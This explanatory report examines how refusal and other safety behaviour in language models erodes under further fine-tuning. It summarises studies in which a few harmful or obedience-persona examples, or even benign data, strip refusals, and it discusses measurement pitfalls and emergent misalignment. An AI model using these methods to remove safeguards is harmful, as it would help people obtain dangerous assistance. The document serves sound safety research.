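# How quickly, and along what path, safety behaviour erodes when a language model is trained further

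## Further training and the behaviours it can remove

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of chat assistants train their models to be helpful and to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. Both behaviours depend on the same weights, so training the model again for another purpose can weaken its refusals. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that this happens, sometimes within a few updates and sometimes on data that contains nothing harmful. *Erosion* means the weakening, during further training, of a safety behaviour the model had at the start.

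### From raw text to chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and many skills. Most companies don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion more to get them used to long documents.

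Pretraining produces a base model. The model contains a lot of knowledge, but it may follow a question with another question, because text on the web often continues that way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, calls this state "knowledge without behavior".

Post-training teaches a model the behaviours that further training can remove. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Preference optimisation instead uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those picks, and the chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the comparisons directly, without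 a separate reward model. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code. Models learn to refuse mainly in the first two stages, from demonstrations of refusing and from comparisons in which the refusal is picked as the better answer.

Training hard against a reward can wreck a model's language, so developers usually add a penalty for straying from a reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this penalty in its account of the standard RLHF pipeline. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, with π(y|x) the probability that the current model gives to answer y and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's probability,

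KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as the current model gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. KL divergence therefore measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, which does not necessarily correspond to how much its weights have changed.

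Ettinger and colleagues estimate that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Much of the post-training time went on trial runs and testing. A model learns the behaviours of an assistant, including refusals, late in training and in a small share of the total time.

### Why people train a finished model again

An organisation may train a model further to suit its own needs, such as a hospital that wants text in its own format or a software firm that wants the model to know its products. Many developers publish their models' weights, which users can download and train on whatever they like. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public repository, reported that it had more than 2 million public models in 2025 and that users were increasingly uploading fine-tuned versions of other people's work. By August 2026 it counted 151,448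 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, though not every derivative involves new training.

Others pay for a fine-tuning service. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the start-up released its first model intending customers to fine-tune it. OpenAI, by contrast, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will take no new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* notice. The original developers also keep training their models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production post-training as an ongoing process in which teams keep revising the data and the safety policies.

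### What happens in a training run

Most further training is supervised fine-tuning, and its objective is short. Given m examples, each with a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u and a target answer a, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

−Σ_i log p(a_i | s_i, u_i; θ).

The objective is to make the target answers as probable as possible. No term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so unless the examples include refusals, whatever happens to that behaviour is a side effect.

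The computer works towards the minimum in *training steps*. At each step it takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient g (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η·g.

The *learning rate* η sets how far the weights move at each step, even with common optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient first. The *batch size* is the number of examples per step, and an *epoch* is one pass through the data set. Ten examples in batches of ten, repeated for five epochs, make five steps. Fifty thousand examples in batches of 128 make about 390 steps in one epoch.

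A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at a given training step. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* documentation treats each checkpoint as a model ready for use, so a developer can test its safety as they would any other model's. The safety scores of successive checkpoints from one run form a *trajectory*, and the *onset* of erosion is the first checkpoint that scores reliably worse than the starting model.

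### Low-rank adapters

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and many people use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix W frozen and adding a small trainable correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. The *rank* r is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step.

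The constant α scales the whole correction. Hu and colleagues note that, under the Adam optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. BA is a sum of r pieces that all start with the same expected update, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. As a result, the learning curves for different ranks in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* were nearly identical early in training.

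Studies of rank can be hard to compare because two experiments that both vary the rank may differ in whether they also change the multiplier α/r. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes how some practitioners fix α at 32 or 64, while others tie it to the rank (α = r or α = 2r). With α fixed at 32, going from rank 8 to rank 64 cuts the multiplier from 4 to 0.5. With α = 2r, the multiplier stays at 2 and the correction grows with the rank. Without the compensating division by r, doubling the rank would roughly double the correction, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

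### Which behaviours, and how researchers score them

Researchers most often test whether a model refuses harmful requests. They send it a fixed list of such requests and report the *attack success rate* (ASR), which is the share that it does not refuse or, by a stricter measure, the share that it answers harmfully. The simplest way to score the answers is to search them for stock refusal phrases. A more precise way is to have a second language model grade them, although these graders also make mistakes.

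A second kind of behaviour is the values a model expresses, meaning the positions it takes on contested questions. Researchers use a classifier to label the *stance* of each answer as for, against or neutral, then track how the mix of labels shifts. *Value Drifts* (2025) uses this method to trace values through post-training.

The remaining safety behaviour is the absence of broad deception or malice after training on one narrow task. Such training can make a well-behaved model broadly deceptive or malicious, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites Betley and colleagues (2025) for the evidence. To measure it, researchers ask the model open questions unrelated to the training task and count the answers that a judge marks as misaligned.

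### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a study of refusals in two chat models: Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights were public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's paid service. They wrote 330 harmful instructions to test the models, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does all that the user asked). The *harmfulness score* is the average grade, and the *harmfulness rate* is the share of answers graded 5.

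Qi and colleagues used three kinds of training data. The first consisted of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second, the "identity-shifting" set, had ten hand-written conversations in which the model takes on a persona devoted to obedience. None contained harmful material, and OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag any. The third kind was benign public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images. The researchers first removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca (1,902 of about 52,000) and Dolly (387 of about 15,000), so these runs show what happens when developers don't add refusals to the training data.

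Harmfulness rates before and after training were as follows. The starting values differ because each data set came with its own system prompt.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
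| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

In the first row, Llama was trained on ten examples for five epochs, a total of five training steps, and then complied fully with half of the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Qi and some of the same co-authors later argued more specifically that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

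Training on the 100 harmful examples weakened the models' refusals but left most of their general ability intact. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.46 out of 10 afterwards on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, compared with 8.00 before. Training it for one epoch on Alpaca instead lowered the score to 6.68 but weakened its refusals much less.

The effects in the benign rows are smaller but arguably more worrying, because the people who run such training have no reason to expect trouble. The Llama runs followed Meta's official recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The damage also varied by category, which a single average doesn't show. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than the other categories.

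How much benign training erodes safety depends a good deal on the set-up. Across eight combinations of learning rate and batch size, one epoch of Alpaca left Llama with a harmfulness rate between 15.8% and 46.4%. LoRA gave no protection, ending at 25.2% against 16.1% for full fine-tuning. However, the LoRA run used batches of 16 and the full run batches of 128. Full fine-tuning with batches of 16 reached 23.6%, so most of the gap may not be due to LoRA. The measured harm also depends on the test. On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, the Alpaca-trained Llama had an ASR of only 5.2% when responses were scored by a phrase search instead of GPT-4.

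Later work has found the same basic effect in newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 100 benign Alpaca examples were enough to raise the attack success rate of a Llama 3 chat model to 75.4%, and that Qwen2.5 showed the same trend. This figure is higher than in the 2023 work, but the model, the amount of data and the score all differ, so it does not mean that models have become more fragile. The cause is less settled. Qi and colleagues suggested either forgetting or a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. According to *DataShield* (2026), benign fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognise harm intact but makes it more compliant in general. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists other possible causes, including brittle safety training and the original model's resistance to alignment.

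One way to choose between such explanations is to measure the decline as it happens, but the 2023 experiments mostly compare a starting model with a finished one. The identity-shifting runs come closest to showing a path. Llama's harmfulness rate was 54.2% after three epochs, each a single step, then 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten. On the same data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on Alpaca, its rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five, perhaps because overfitting had made it worse at answering requests, including harmful ones.

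So the decline need not be steady, or even go in one direction. One epoch of Alpaca at the official batch size is about 390 steps, with no measurement between the first and the last. Llama's rise from 0.3% to 16.1% could have come in the first ten steps, built up evenly over the epoch, or peaked partway through and then partly reversed.

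## Measuring a decline and recognising a false one

People who ask how fast a model's safety erodes may have different features of the trajectory in mind. Let h(t) be the ASR or harmfulness rate after t training steps, so that a higher number is worse and h(0) is the starting value. Besides the onset, these quantities describe most of what matters:

- *Time to threshold* is the first step at which h(t) reaches a fixed level, such as 20%.
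- *Steepest slope* is the largest value of [h(t₂) − h(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁) between neighbouring checkpoints.
- *Final level* is h(T), where T is the last step.
- *Recovery* is the share of the rise that later reverses, [h_peak − h(T)] / [h_peak − h(0)].

If the results after three, five and ten steps in the 2023 identity-shifting runs on Llama are treated as points on one path, harmfulness passes 50% by step 3, peaks at 72.1% and ends at 68.2%, a recovery of about 5% from the peak. The steepest measured slope is 18 points per step, between the start and step 3. Nobody tested the model after steps 1 and 2, so the true maximum slope could be much higher.

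Gaps between tests can also hide a decline completely. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and tested them after every step, not just at the end of each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed when a new task began, then partly recovered. On one benchmark, the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 0.5% with a test at every step and 3.6% with a test every 1,000 steps. Average accuracy over all tasks at the end was 32.9%, which does not reveal the collapse. These were small image networks, so the size of the drop tells us little about refusals, but a safety test run only at the end of training can miss a temporary drop in the same way.

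### Faster per what?

Measuring speed also requires a unit of training progress. This could be training steps, examples seen, or *weight drift*, the distance between the current weights and those at the start. Developers may care more about *task gain*, the improvement on whatever they are training the model to do.

The invented figures below compare two runs at the point where each first reaches an ASR of 20%.

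| Progress when ASR reaches 20% | Run A (batches of 16) | Run B (batches of 128) | Which eroded faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100 | 40 | B |
| Examples seen | 1,600 | 5,120 | A |
| Weight drift (arbitrary units) | 2.0 | 1.5 | B |
| Gain in task accuracy | 6 points | 12 points | A |

Each of these rankings is valid for a different purpose. Someone deciding how often to save a checkpoint needs the count in steps, and someone testing a theory about distance in weight space needs the drift. A developer who plans to stop at a certain task accuracy needs the last row.

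### A rise and fall over five epochs

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council, argues for something like that last row. Many safety experiments use more or less arbitrary training settings, but practitioners choose settings that make the model good at a task. The researchers therefore mostly chose tasks whose answers they could check.

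They fine-tuned four chat models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) on Alpaca and four other benign data sets. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and Science10k contains science questions with reasoning. The other two have very short answers, a single letter for ARC's multiple-choice science questions and "True" or "False" for BoolQ's reading questions.

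The team used LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, adapting either all the linear layers or only the attention query and value matrices. They set α equal to the rank r, which kept the multiplier α/r at 1. Every run lasted five epochs, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 16 (smaller when memory ran short). Epochs are a poor unit for comparing these data sets because, with batches of 16, five epochs of ARC take about 690 steps, fewer than one epoch of Alpaca.

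After each epoch, the researchers sent the model 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier from Meta, judged whether each reply was unsafe. For the Alpaca runs they used a second judge, a Mistral model from the SORRY-Bench safety test that was trained to decide whether a reply complies with the request.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8B models ended close to where they started, and only Llama 1B showed an average increase. Qwen 4B, which began at an unusually high 27.0%, generally became safer. Accuracy on the target task kept rising in nearly all the runs, so most practitioners would keep the last checkpoint. Someone who stopped after one epoch to limit the damage could have ended up with a more harmful model.

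The table gives Llama Guard's harmfulness rates before training and at the most accurate checkpoint for each task. Alpaca is missing because it has no standard measure of accuracy.

| Model | Before | GSM8k | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
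| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two alarming Qwen results on ARC may partly reflect overfitting to the answer format. The researchers read the replies and found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ had often overfitted in this way, responding to safety prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. In Qwen 4B, the harmfulness rate rose along with the replies' perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model (here GPT-2). The 48.7% therefore probably reflects, in large part, a model that had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

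The later fall in harmfulness is harder to dismiss because, in Llama 8B, it also appears on Alpaca, GSM8k and Science10k, where the models wrote full answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know what causes it.

### Why a judge gets broken replies wrong

Llama Guard was trained to classify ordinary conversations, not a request for help with a crime followed by the letter "C". Other judges also classify unfamiliar text less reliably. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human-checked labels and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was harsh because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and many of those came from deliberate attacks. Llama Guard surely does better on ordinary refusals, but high agreement with people on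 one kind of text doesn't guarantee high agreement on another.

Searching for refusal phrases doesn't help here either. The letter "C" contains no refusal, so it counts as a successful attack.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside the safety score. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the training task, for example by giving multiple-choice questions to a model that now answers only in letters. A simpler fix is to give the judge a separate label for broken replies. The grading instructions in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for instance, have separate labels for harmful text, failure to refuse and gibberish.

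### Refusal, harmlessness and coherence

These labels matter because a model can lose one of the three properties and keep the others. One prompt in the Canadian tests was written as if by a murderer who wanted a guide to destroying the evidence. The original Llama 8B began its reply with "I can't fulfill that request" but then gave cleaning tips. A phrase search would score this as a refusal, but Llama Guard marked it unsafe. After training on BoolQ, the same model replied "FALSE", which Llama Guard also marked unsafe, though it gave no help with destroying evidence. Llama Guard's verdict was therefore the same both times, even though the model gave advice before the training and none after it.

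The last difficult case is a response that is harmless but not a refusal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned Llama model that was asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner and responded with a vague prediction about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, but Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, gave it 0.04.

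A falling refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that safety behaviour has eroded, because some newer models are meant to give harmless answers to risky questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to offer general, non-operational help where an outright refusal would be excessive.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) handles mixed replies by giving each reply two scores from 0 to 2. One measures whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation, so a reply that gives instructions can still be a violation even if it opens with disapproval. The benchmark's automatic judges still tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

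The choice of measure can reverse the direction of a trajectory. On Llama 1B, Vishnubhotla and colleagues often found that harmfulness fell from the first epoch to the fifth while compliance rose. The choice of prompts can also change the direction. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B was much less harmful than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on a set drawn from BeaverTails, another safety collection.

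Some of a measured change in safety may only be a change in style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that safety judges respond to surface features and can be inconsistent when they repeat the same task. An apologetic opening alone can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Response length can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently instant realignment depended largely on response length.

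### How much the same experiment varies

Repeating an experiment can give different results even with the same judge and prompts. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on either Dolly or an equally large sample of Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained every combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as the order of the examples. Including a further experiment described below, they tested 150 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts.

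In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs of training on Dolly complied with 73% of the harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Scores also varied when the same model was tested several times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average compliance, but the ranges overlapped, so a team with only one run might have concluded the opposite. The change had no clear effect on Mistral.

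Compliance increased substantially over the original model in every combination of model and data set, so random variation doesn't cast doubt on erosion itself. But it makes small differences between methods unreliable, along with any estimate of when erosion begins that is based on a single run.

To test whether the fine-tuning process itself was to blame, the researchers had Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those. This eroded safety far less than training on the original answers did, and one epoch on the self-written Dolly answers made the model safer. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content or format in the data, and much less from LoRA or reduced numerical precision.

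They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and it became safer on average. OpenAI's log showed a safety evaluation after training, so the improvement could have come from the data, the company's safeguards or both.

For the open models, compliance rose or stayed high through all five epochs, without the later recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Fraser's team used batches of 64, so their five epochs came to about 1,140 steps, which is less than one and a half epochs of the later study's Alpaca runs. Their learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, was also a tenth of the later study's, so their runs could have ended before harmfulness began to fall. The earlier study also measured compliance, which rose overall for Llama 1B in the later study too. It's hard to say which difference matters more without runs that use the same settings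 and judge.

Models that nobody has fine-tuned also respond inconsistently to harmful prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times each, varying the temperature and seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single reply matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. The overall ASR is steadier than the results for individual prompts, especially with a large sample, because flips on different prompts partly cancel out.

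### When a smooth change looks sudden

If the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes doesn't, refusal can be treated as a probability. Suppose that training lowers the average refusal probability by 10 points from each checkpoint to the next, and that the probabilities for individual prompts are spread evenly within 10 points of the average. A tester who samples replies at random will see the ASR rise by 10 points at each checkpoint. A tester who sets the temperature to zero always gets the model's likelier response, so the model refuses each prompt until that prompt's refusal probability drops below 50%, and complies after that.

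| Checkpoint | Average refusal probability | ASR with random sampling | ASR at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 30% | 70% | 100% |

At temperature zero, the onset comes at checkpoint 4 instead of checkpoint 1, and the steepest slope is five times as steep. The weights are identical in both columns. (A real model chooses one token at a time, but the arithmetic is the same if its opening token settles whether it refuses.)

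*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. If Z is a continuous hidden score and τ a threshold, a pass/fail test measures A = P(Z > τ), which can change sharply even when Z shifts smoothly. The change is sharpest when the prompts have similar scores, because they all cross the threshold at about the same time.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) applied this reasoning to skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get bigger. It also described a second way that scoring can create a false jump, which is to require a whole sequence to be correct. If each of L tokens is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p^L. For ten tokens, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the pass rate from 11% to 60%. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of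 the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two measures, multiple-choice grades and exact matches. The 2023 harmfulness rate has a similar weakness because it counts only replies with the top grade of 5, so a model's replies could worsen from grade 1 to grade 4 without changing the rate.

Not every jump is an artefact. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through pretraining and found that scores on two multiple-choice exams rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level. The jump remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores. A sudden rise in ASR is therefore a reason to check a continuous measure before deciding whether the rise is an artefact.

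For refusals, one such measure is the log-probability that the model opens with "I can't". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used it on Llama 3.2 3B, where about 88% of refusals began that way. The measure predicted which prompts the model would refuse only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also misses refusals that begin differently, so if a model only changes its wording, its refusal behaviour could appear to have eroded.

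Log-probabilities can shift greatly without changing any replies. *Safety Offset Learning* compared 658 pairs of original and rewritten prompts on one model before any fine-tuning. A phrase search found no refusals in the replies to the rewritten prompts. But the sentence "I can't fulfill that request" was more probable after the rewritten prompt than after the original in 99.7% of the pairs, typically by a factor of about ten million. Its typical probability after the rewritten prompt was still only about 1 in 4,300, so the model answered anyway.

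## How refusal changes from step to step

Some models answer half of all harmful requests within five training steps, while others still refuse nearly all of them after a thousand. The data, the training method and the test all contribute to this difference, and two studies rarely match on all three.

### What a single step can do

One training step can weaken refusals even when the example is harmless. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, explained how with a first-order approximation. Let z be a harmless training example and z′ a harmful request paired with a compliant answer. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on z, meaning the negative log-probability of its answer. One step of gradient descent on z moves the weights from θ to θ′ and lowers the loss on z′ by about

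ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η · ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, the step that makes the harmless answer more likely also makes the harmful one more likely.

He and her colleagues scored Alpaca examples with a version of this measure and fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 high-scoring ones. Training took 25 steps, with five epochs in batches of 20. GPT-3.5 then graded the model's answers to AdvBench's 520 requests, and the ASR counted only answers with the top grade for harm. Averaged over five seeds, it rose from 0% to 66.5%, about the same as after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to 13.0%.

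Most of the damage came early. He et al. compared training lengths and measured an attack success rate of 48.8% after one epoch (five steps) and 54.8% after five epochs (25 steps). The six-point difference is about as large as the variation between seeds, so the last 20 steps may have had no effect.

The approximation also made some wrong predictions. The gradients of random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from those of the harmful examples (average cosine similarity −0.04), so training on them should have made harmful answers a little less likely, yet the ASR rose. Ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful ones also failed, as the 100 least similar examples produced a higher ASR (53.1%) than the 100 most similar (46.6%). The ranking worked once the researchers also compared each example with refusals of the same harmful requests, and the two ends of the list then produced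 ASRs of 66.5% and 3.8%.

A likely reason is that compliance and refusal compete as answers to the same request. If g is the gradient on the training example, the balance between them shifts in one step by about

Δ log [p(comply) / p(refuse)] ≈ η · (⟨g, g_comply⟩ − ⟨g, g_refuse⟩).

An example that barely affects the compliant answer can therefore still do damage by making the refusal much less likely.

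### A gradual decline over a thousand steps

Refusal doesn't always collapse within a few steps of training on openly harmful data. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten synthetic harmful examples and tracked changes inside the model as well as its ASR. Each layer of the model turns the prompt into a hidden state h, a long list of numbers. Earlier interpretability work had found that refusals depend on a few directions in the space of hidden states. Asif and Amiri estimated k of these directions in the original model and collected them in a matrix B₀.

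They then took several measurements at successive checkpoints. *Alignment* is the cosine similarity between a harmful prompt's hidden state and its projection B₀B₀ᵀh, the part that lies along the refusal directions. A fall means that harmful prompts activate those directions less. *Cone drift* compares the original directions with a set B_t estimated afresh at step t:

drift = 1 − (1/k) · ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*,

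where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Drift is 0 if both sets span the same subspace and 1 if the two subspaces are perpendicular.

The first four columns below give their results. The other three, calculated from those results, show how much of the total change had happened by each step.

| Step | ASR | Alignment | Cone drift | Change in ASR | Change in log-odds of ASR | Change in alignment |
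|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.85 | 0.07 | 12% | 22% | 21% |
| 200 | 17% | 0.79 | 0.13 | 29% | 45% | 43% |
| 400 | 23% | 0.73 | 0.19 | 47% | 62% | 64% |
| 700 | 31% | 0.68 | 0.25 | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The steepest change is 6 points in 100 steps. Llama-2 lost refusals about 300 times as fast in the 2023 identity-shifting runs, at 18 points per step. The training method probably accounts for part of the difference. The final row matches Asif and Amiri's results for representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its hidden states. LoRA did more damage with the same ten examples, with a final attack success rate of 69% to 75% on three sets of harmful prompts.

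In this run, alignment gave little information about timing that a rescaled ASR would not have given. By step 200, alignment had completed 43% of its fall and the ASR only 29% of its rise, which makes the internal measures look like an early warning. But the ASR is a proportion, and a proportion near zero responds weakly to a steady change in whatever drives it. Converting the ASR to log-odds, log[ASR / (1 − ASR)], removes that effect, and 45% of the change in log-odds had happened by step 200. The close match with alignment could be partly luck, since there were only six checkpoints and the figures were rounded to two decimals.

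Two quantities that both change throughout training will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so Asif and Amiri's better evidence is an intervention. They penalised any edit that moved hidden states along the refusal directions, which lowered the ASR after 1,000 steps from 41% to 12%. A score for general usefulness dropped only from 0.781 to 0.772, so the penalty didn't work simply by preventing the model from learning. A penalty five times as strong kept the ASR at its starting value of 7% but lowered the usefulness score to 0.749.

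### An early jump, then a plateau

*When Safety Routing Breaks* has the clearest case of a model suddenly losing refusal when trained on harmless data. The paper trained Llama 3.1 8B for five epochs on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning, in batches of 20, took 25 or 1,250 steps, while LoRA took roughly 20 or 785 because its batches were larger. GPT-4o mini judged the answers to the harmful instructions from the 2023 study.

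The researchers started from Meta's chat model and two versions of it that they had given extra refusal training. Each attack success rate (ASR) in the table is an average over two seeds.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
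| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Under full fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) jumps within 25 steps, and training for fifty times as many steps barely changes it further. A version aligned with DPO showed the same pattern, with ASR rising from 0% to 67.0% and then to 67.9%. The shorter and longer runs were separate, not checkpoints from one run, so the ASR could have dipped or peaked in between.

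A starting ASR of 0% is also a poor predictor of how long refusals will last. The model with 256 extra safety examples refused everything at the start but ended up worse than Meta's original after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

With LoRA, safety eroded later. Meta's model was, if anything, slightly safer after 100 examples, and most of the erosion appeared only with longer training. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so LoRA may not be the only reason for the delay.

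The full fine-tuning runs damaged the model's general ability as well as its refusals. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, Meta's model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Few developers would deploy a model in that state. The long LoRA run is more worrying in practice, because that model complied with 44.8% of the harmful requests but still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so a developer who checked only its general ability would find little wrong.

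### Does the data have to conflict with safety?

He and colleagues' approximation suggests that leaving out the examples whose gradients work against refusal could avoid the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this by ranking Alpaca examples with two published methods and training on the 100 that each method rated least likely to conflict with safety. With the first method, the three starting models ended with an ASR between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. With the second, the range was 61.8% to 70.6%, and one model had a higher ASR than with random examples. The researchers concluded that conflict makes the loss of refusal more severe but isn't necessary for it.

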